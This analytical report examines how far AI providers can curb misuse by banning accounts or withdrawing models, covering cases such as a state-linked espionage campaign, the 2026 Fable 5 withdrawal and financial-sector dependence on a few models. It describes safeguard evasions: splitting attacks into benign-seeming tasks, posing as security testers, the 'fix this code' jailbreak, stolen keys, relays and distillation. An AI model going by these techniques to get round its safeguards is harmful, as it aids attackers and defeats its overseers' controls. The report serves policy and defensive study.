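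Marginal risk depends largely on *q*, the share of the harm that returns after access is revoked. If free tools are just as good, the gang switches to them and almost all the harm returns. Because *q* measures harm rather than the number of people who switch, it is 0.5 if the whole gang moves to a weaker model and robs half as many victims.

Real misuse is rarely this steady. Anthropic banned several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of their breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they used one stolen developer token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban three weeks later averts none of the harm from breaches like these, though it may prevent the next one.

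The formula also leaves out criminals who never try a model because they expect its provider to catch them, which would make revocable access look less useful than it is. It doesn't count legitimate users' losses either. These losses are usually small when a provider closes one gang's accounts, but could easily exceed the benefit if the provider withdrew the whole model to stop that gang.

### Three cut-offs and what followed

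In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

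The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A human needed only two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack.

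The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It did not say when the group had started, so outsiders cannot work out *D*. The bans stopped those accounts from using Claude, but Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams, which could presumably keep spying without Claude.

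The group may also have been able to replace Claude with another capable model, because its system relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, connected through an open standard for linking models to other software. Claude sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. These mistakes may explain the low number of successful breaches as much as the bans do.

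On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In response, Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. It cut off some of the unit's services on 25 September (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services*, 2025), 50 days after the article appeared.

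In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting elements of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence about the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith did not say when the surveillance began. Microsoft does not read customers' content in this kind of investigation, so it searched its own business records. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not have obtained itself.

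The unit had apparently moved the recordings before the cut-off. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that it had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in the Netherlands and appears to have moved them out of the country in early August, within days of The Guardian's article. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. CBS News reported that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had answered The Guardian's questions about this.

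If those sources are right, the cut-off did little to stop the unit from storing the calls, because the unit had several weeks' warning and another supplier in mind. It may have done more to interrupt the unit's use of Microsoft's AI services. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, described the episode as proof that private companies as well as governments can use kill switches. The episode could also make other customers more cautious. Anthropic, by contrast, published its account of the Chinese campaign in November, well after banning the accounts.

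The third case shows displacement most clearly. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research aimed to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous, and the researchers planned to do it at a military institute. Anthropic did not claim that the researchers intended harm.

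Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform disguised its location by sending traffic through the United States, and used a version of the service that kept no record of prompts or answers. The same month, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay network.

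The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through Anthropic's partners. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results. The classifier had blocked every exchange linked to the original request, so in this case blocking individual requests worked better than banning the people who sent them.

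### Where misuse goes

Some banned users return to the same provider through new accounts. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Resellers make this easier by opening accounts with false identities and stolen cards and selling access to anyone, so a banned customer may only need to find another reseller.

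Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Criminals search public code, phone apps and websites for API keys that companies have accidentally exposed, and some sell the keys they find. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but the attacker may already have another.

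Other people change providers, or use several from the start. A China-based company ran more than 20 fake dating apps, using Claude to conduct the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make pictures. In two weeks of April 2026, the apps' invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies. If Anthropic had acted alone, the operator would have lost only the part of the system that ran on Claude, and might have been able to replace it.

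Blocking misuse on stronger models reduces harm even if the user switches to a weaker one. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged their help to be limited and mainly clerical. The blocks did not stop the research, but they seem to have kept the researcher from getting the most useful help.

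A few users had also prepared to work without a provider. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude. A military researcher in China, who used Claude to plan attacks on air defences, had connected software built with Claude to a second model on an internal network. Anthropic could revoke access to Claude in both cases, but it could not take back the software already made with it.

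These cases suggest that *q* is often substantial, but they can't be used to calculate it. Even people who return have to spend time and money on new accounts, and they risk being caught again. A provider that keeps banning them might reduce the harm considerably without getting rid of them.

### What the ban counts leave out

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each six-month period. The figures below cover late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026).

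| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

These totals do not measure misuse. The latest edition says that Anthropic may ban people for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude in a country it does not serve, as well as for dangerous requests. Earlier editions mention only its usage policy, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. A single organisation can also add thousands to the total, as Alibaba did.

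Even a consistent count of bans would be hard to interpret. Bans may rise because misuse rises, because detection improves, or because the same people keep opening new accounts. A provider that failed to detect any misuse would ban nobody, and its users would wrongly appear well behaved.

The appeals data are just as ambiguous. Anthropic overturned only about 3% of the bans that people appealed in the second half of 2025, which suggests that most were justified under its rules. But fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed. Criminals with throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, and some honest users may have given up.

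A smaller set of accounts gives a better idea of serious misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail for a thorough analysis. About two-thirds of the users used Claude to help prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 54 used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

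Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% in the next six. Bans evidently did not stop the remaining attackers from becoming more dangerous, though the increase might have been larger without the bans. Dangerous users have also become harder to identify, because the model can now supply much of the expertise. The least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

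To measure what bans achieve, researchers would need to compare banned misusers with similar ones the provider had not banned, but no responsible company would let known criminals continue for an experiment. Without that comparison, even an apparent success is hard to judge. For example, Anthropic removed an account that a French advertising company had used to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Hardly any real readers engaged with them. Anthropic says it acted before the operation could build an audience, but it also says that influence operations often fail to find one, so this one might have failed even without the ban.

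A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's strongest models. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved Fable or the Mythos models. That would be consistent with effective safeguards, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two months of the period the report covers, December to August. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample of the misuse it found, let alone the misuse it missed.

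### Copies beyond the switch

One way around a kill switch is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is legitimate, and companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to labs distilling its models secretly and without permission, which its terms forbid.

Shevlane foresaw the problem in 2022 and suggested limiting how many questions each user could ask. This is not enough when a campaign spreads its questions over thousands of accounts. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges that it attributed to Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million a day, or fewer than 900 each, and a busy software company could easily send as many. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that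 it can ban them together.

Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It found that both companies had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and kept answers for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model, and some unknowingly sent an American company confidential material, including surveillance footage and working passwords for a Russian government database.

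Banning a lab can stop it from collecting more answers, but it can't remove what the lab's model has already learned from them. Anthropic's research found that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could help the trained model reach dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress these dangers, since the labs it accuses are its competitors. Still, a lab that copies a model for its abilities has little reason to copy its refusals.

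Safeguards on the teacher model can still make its skills harder to copy. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards kept spoiling the results. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. As with the bird flu researcher, Anthropic protected its best model but didn't stop the project.

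Theft of the weights would be worse for the provider, because the thief could run the original model without any of the outside safeguards. Criminals are already trying to reach unreleased models by other routes. One Russian-speaking group that used to attack hotel booking sites attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. It did steal API keys from an AI vendor, but the owners can cancel them.

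Researchers have looked for ways to keep some control over a model that runs on someone else's computer. A self-driving car, for example, needs its model on board because it can't rely on a constant internet connection. Shevlane describes encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, and selling licences that expire, but expected such methods to be less secure than hosting. Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nothing could reliably stop people from removing an open model's safeguards.

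Open-weight models limit the usefulness of a kill switch even when nobody steals or copies a hosted model. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest hosted models. A provider's power to cut people off can matter for roughly that long for any particular dangerous ability. Once a freely available model can write the same attack code, a banned user loses little by switching to it, and *q* approaches 1. A few months' delay may still be valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that such a model would find. It helps much less against biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take far longer than repairing a program.

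## What happened when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models, from all customers worldwide to comply with a US government order about foreign users. The models had been available for three days. A note from the technology research firm Gartner, *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, describes this as the first time a government had stepped in to block a live model of this kind.

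The times in the table are in US Eastern Time and come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
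| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access |
| 26 June | The government lets Mythos 5 return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, and on the big clouds soon afterwards |

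### The release and the Amazon report

From the start, Anthropic had described this class of model as dangerous. In April 2026 it gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of technology and financial firms through Project Glasswing. The model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks, and Anthropic wanted these firms to fix their own software before criminals had a similar model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer, and the public got Fable 5, which has more than any model Anthropic had released before. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

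Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak. But The Stack reported that on launch day a lead tester at the UK institute announced "substantial progress" towards one.

Researchers at Amazon were also testing Fable 5. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business. The fullest public description of the test comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, because Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable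 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when the researchers then asked it to "fix this code", it did.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to find a program's weaknesses. The researchers also took several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic later said that in one case the model wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

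Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

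### Friday 12 June

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, spoke of a "national security threat", gave no details and set the 90-minute deadline. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

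Anthropic seems to have responded to the request. Its staff argued by phone that the bypass was simple, worked on other models and revealed no fault in Fable 5's safety systems. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision.

Anthropic took the models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, and little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Restoring them took far longer. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday without an agreement to lift the controls, which the government kept in place for another two weeks. To restore a model, a provider has to satisfy whoever ordered the withdrawal, but the letter contained no details of the danger Anthropic was supposed to remove.

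### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department, which runs these controls, can also require a licence for a particular export by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the method familiar but the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

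The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. This rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the US as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, showing the technology to a Canadian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents, but it applied to many of Anthropic's own employees.

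To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it had never asked for. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, notes that people open an account with little more than an email address and a form. Even accurate location data would not show whether a user in San Francisco was a US citizen.

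Nationality was harder to check when people used the models through a business customer. If an American hospital's discharge-letter software had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have received requests carrying the hospital's credential, with no information about which doctor was using the software or that doctor's nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that the rule could cover any internal tool or automated agent that passed a foreign employee's request to the models. *Total Recall*, from the research firm Forrester, concluded that Anthropic would have had to collect citizenship details from its subscribers and staff, and then ensure that its business customers and resellers could also bar foreigners.

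Anthropic could not do this in an evening, and the order took effect immediately, so everyone lost access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

It is also doubtful that the rule applies to a hosted model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that a Fable 5 user receives answers without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the department's rules do not treat the release of an ordinary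 program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from the finished program to its source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered another argument for the government, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyberweapons. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face. But the argument fits the published letter poorly, because Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer. A control on the weights alone would have been easier to defend in law and would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

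After the shutdown, software that called Fable 5 received a "404" error, the standard code for "not found", according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on a small site for developers. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer could often restore service by changing the model's name in its software. Gartner advised companies not to switch models automatically, because a weaker model might do the job worse or behave differently around safety.

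### How dangerous was the bypass?

Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Officials told Axios that no other model on the market had passed the bar Mythos set for hacking ability, so they did not consider the others a threat to national security. Some people outside the administration agreed with the order. The law firm Steptoe noted that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the legal case for acting quickly, which is that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical argument later.

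According to Nolan, unnamed sources told the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest, could also write the one piece of attack code. If Anthropic is right, almost all the misuse the withdrawal stopped could have continued on another model the same evening.

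Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but outside experts made similar claims. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals argued in an open letter that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, but they had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had, and she had read it at Anthropic's request. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which she was criticising.

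Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about, so their test shows that Fable 5 would do a modest task it was supposed to refuse. It doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone seeking abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities and the request fell within its classifiers' safety margin. An official could accept all this and still reasonably worry that, if a change of wording worked within three days, somebody would soon find something worse. The UK institute's early results make that worry more credible.

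But the same fear applies to every strong model, since none resists all jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that a standard of recalling models over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied across the industry. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a government should act when a safeguard fails or only when the failure gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and less about what Amazon found. In June 2026 no published rule covered this. Anthropic and its partners began drafting their severity scale for jailbreaks partly in response.

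### Was the order political?

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label no US company had received before, and Anthropic went to court. When the export controls arrived, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

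An unnamed source suggested to Axios that Anthropic had made things worse by showing Amazon's report to Moussouris, whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some export restrictions on AI may be justified, told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about its motives. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could find the same flaws.

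Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some of the evidence supports him. Herrera and Nolan describe a separate loss of trust over Project Glasswing. The government had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them abroad. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. SK Telecom, which other reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it with China.

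The same newspaper reported that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report may have been the immediate trigger for the order more than its underlying cause. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the government also required an early look at OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. That suggests a general change in policy towards the strongest models, though Anthropic was the only company that had to withdraw a model already on sale.

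*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits a few days earlier, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. These motives are hard to separate from outside, since officials who already distrusted the company would have been less willing to accept its assurances about a jailbreak. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

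### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

Besides training a new classifier against the bypass, Anthropic made four promises to the government. It will give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It will tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will supply staff and computing power for joint research. It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests.

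Only the classifier dealt with the bypass. The promises concern future models and gave the government more influence over Anthropic's releases than it had before the order. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary early access for the government. Forrester observed that the withdrawal ten days later made this access look mandatory.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the company described their view correctly, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted.

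The new classifier disrupted the work of security staff in particular. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could block "fix this code" without making the model worse for people who repair software, and she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had now happened. Fable 5 was passing ordinary coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, and most of the organisations affected would never qualify for Mythos 5. Some users complained that Fable 5 was worse than before its withdrawal. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but did not give a figure for them in its announcement.

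The fix may have improved safety only slightly, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which did everything that Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. On the company's own evidence, the fix inconvenienced people doing honest work and denied attackers very little. The fix would have done more good if the bypass could have been extended to harder tasks, as the government feared.

### How much damage did the withdrawal do?

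Forrester thought the withdrawal probably had little effect on businesses. Many had tried Fable 5 internally, but most had not yet built it into their products. Gartner also judged the immediate impact limited, for the same reason. Both firms inferred this from how briefly the model had been available and did not measure what customers lost.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes software for lawyers, has made the most detailed public complaint of any customer. Its development team includes Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). As the plaintiff, the company had an incentive to describe the damage as severe.

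Legion's account of how far it relied on Fable 5 is also hard to assess. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the model "integral to building and operating its platform", but TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company was still integrating it when access ended. Legion can hardly have come to depend on the model in three days, though it may have planned its next product around it. Legion also argued that it could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. That argument is most persuasive about competitors that used another company's models, because the order removed Fable 5 from everyone else too.

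The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models. This directly harmed safety, because the institute was one of the few bodies skilled enough to find and report serious jailbreaks. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Stack that while the ban lasted, the AI Security Institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried the US government.

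Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown. Carns is the only source for this claim, and Nolan, who reported it, names no hospital and describes no harm to patients. Hospital staff may well have tried the model in its first three days, but patients' care is much less likely to have depended on it already. Politicians in several countries nevertheless took the episode as a warning about relying on American AI.

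Anthropic's losses are equally uncertain. The Stack guessed that the company was losing "huge sums" in business but gave no figure. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors had now seen the government take its best product off the market in a day.

All these losses came from removing a new model while its predecessors stayed up. Customers still had the software, tests and working habits from the week before, and most could go back to them. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of how a hospital or bank would cope without a model it had used for years.

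## How many sectors rely on the same few models?

The harm from withdrawing a model will depend on how many organisations rely on it, how badly they need it and whether they have a tested replacement. Nobody has measured these factors for a whole economy. The best evidence comes from finance, where about three-quarters of the firms in one international survey used OpenAI's models, although many also used another provider's.

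The danger is a common-mode failure, in which many users or systems fail at once because they rely on the same thing. A backup AI product gives less protection if it uses the same model as the first, just as a backup pump does if it shares the first pump's power cable. In an August 2026 letter, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, urged financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the letter was mainly about cyberattacks. A withdrawn model could also disrupt many firms on the same day.

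### Four layers of dependence

An organisation that uses AI relies on suppliers at four layers, and many organisations may share a supplier at any of them.

| Layer | What it supplies | Examples | What stops if the supplier refuses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The program that staff or customers use | Discharge-letter software | One product, for everyone who uses it |
| Model | The answers | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Every application that runs on the model and has no substitute |
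| Cloud | Servers and accounts | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Everything the customer runs there, perhaps including several models |
| Chips | The processors inside the servers | Nvidia, TSMC | Little at first, though growth slows later |

Chips differ from the other layers. A manufacturer can refuse to deliver new ones, but those already in a data centre normally keep running, so a shortage wouldn't cut anyone off overnight. In an essay for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, count training data as a fifth layer. Training data matters less for a kill switch because a provider needs it to build a model but not to run one.

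Some companies work at several layers of the AI supply chain. Google designs chips, rents out servers, trains the Gemini models and sells office software that uses them. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) describes growing competition in hardware and new companies with more flexible offers, but also global technology companies taking control of more of that chain. A bank that ran its main model on Google's cloud and kept Gemini as a backup would depend on Google for both.

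Customers can also depend on a single model without knowing it. Suppose that the hospital with the discharge-letter software also buys a booking chatbot from a second company and billing software from a third. All three products use the same Claude model, one through Microsoft, one through Amazon and one directly from Anthropic, but the hospital's managers may think they have spread the risk because they have three suppliers. The hospital loses one product if Microsoft closes an account, but all three if the model disappears from every platform.

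The hospital may not find this out until it happens. A contract for billing software doesn't have to name the model the software uses, and the supplier may change models without telling its customers. In an extreme case, requests from customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly went to Claude.

Banks have far more staff to investigate their AI systems than most hospitals do, but they struggle too. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked financial firms how well they understood the AI systems they used. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that only 24% claimed deep knowledge of systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. For outside systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances.

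### What the financial surveys found

According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms took part in the same British survey, published in October 2026, and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning roughly those that matter most to the business, the share rose from 35% to 53%.

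The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported with such suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of those reported, and the top three model providers for 44%, so British finance was then more concentrated in its cloud providers than in its model providers. The regulators warned against comparing the years closely because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed.

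A bank that uses both Amazon and Microsoft reports two relationships, so the 79% doesn't measure how many banks would be in trouble if Amazon cut them off. The figures for AI systems mostly describe large firms, because ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems in the survey and almost half of the firms surveyed reported ten systems or fewer.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked firms whose models they use, which is a more useful question here. It surveyed 352 financial firms around the world between October 2025 and January 2026, and 342 answered this question. Each firm could name any number of providers. The table separates fintechs, which are financial companies built around new technology, from traditional institutions such as banks and insurers.

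| Model provider | All firms | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 76% | 85% | 64% |
| Google | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 35% | 42% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 19% | 10% |
| None | 5% | 2% | 9% |

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that five providers supplied over 80% of the models that respondents used. Cloud use was somewhat less concentrated, with 46% of firms using Amazon, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google.

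Firms volunteered for the survey, which probably attracted those most interested in AI, and small firms were over-represented. The survey report also says the market has probably shifted since January 2026. A larger problem is that a firm counts as an OpenAI user whether it runs its fraud checks on GPT or has one employee who polishes emails with it. The 76% therefore shows how widely finance firms use OpenAI's models, but is little guide to how many would struggle without them.

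Regulators often can't fill this gap. The Financial Stability Board told the G20 countries that dependence on outside suppliers was particularly hard to monitor because data were scarce and suppliers not transparent, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that few of the regulators it surveyed collected such data, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years. Britain's first official list of critical suppliers to finance includes the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

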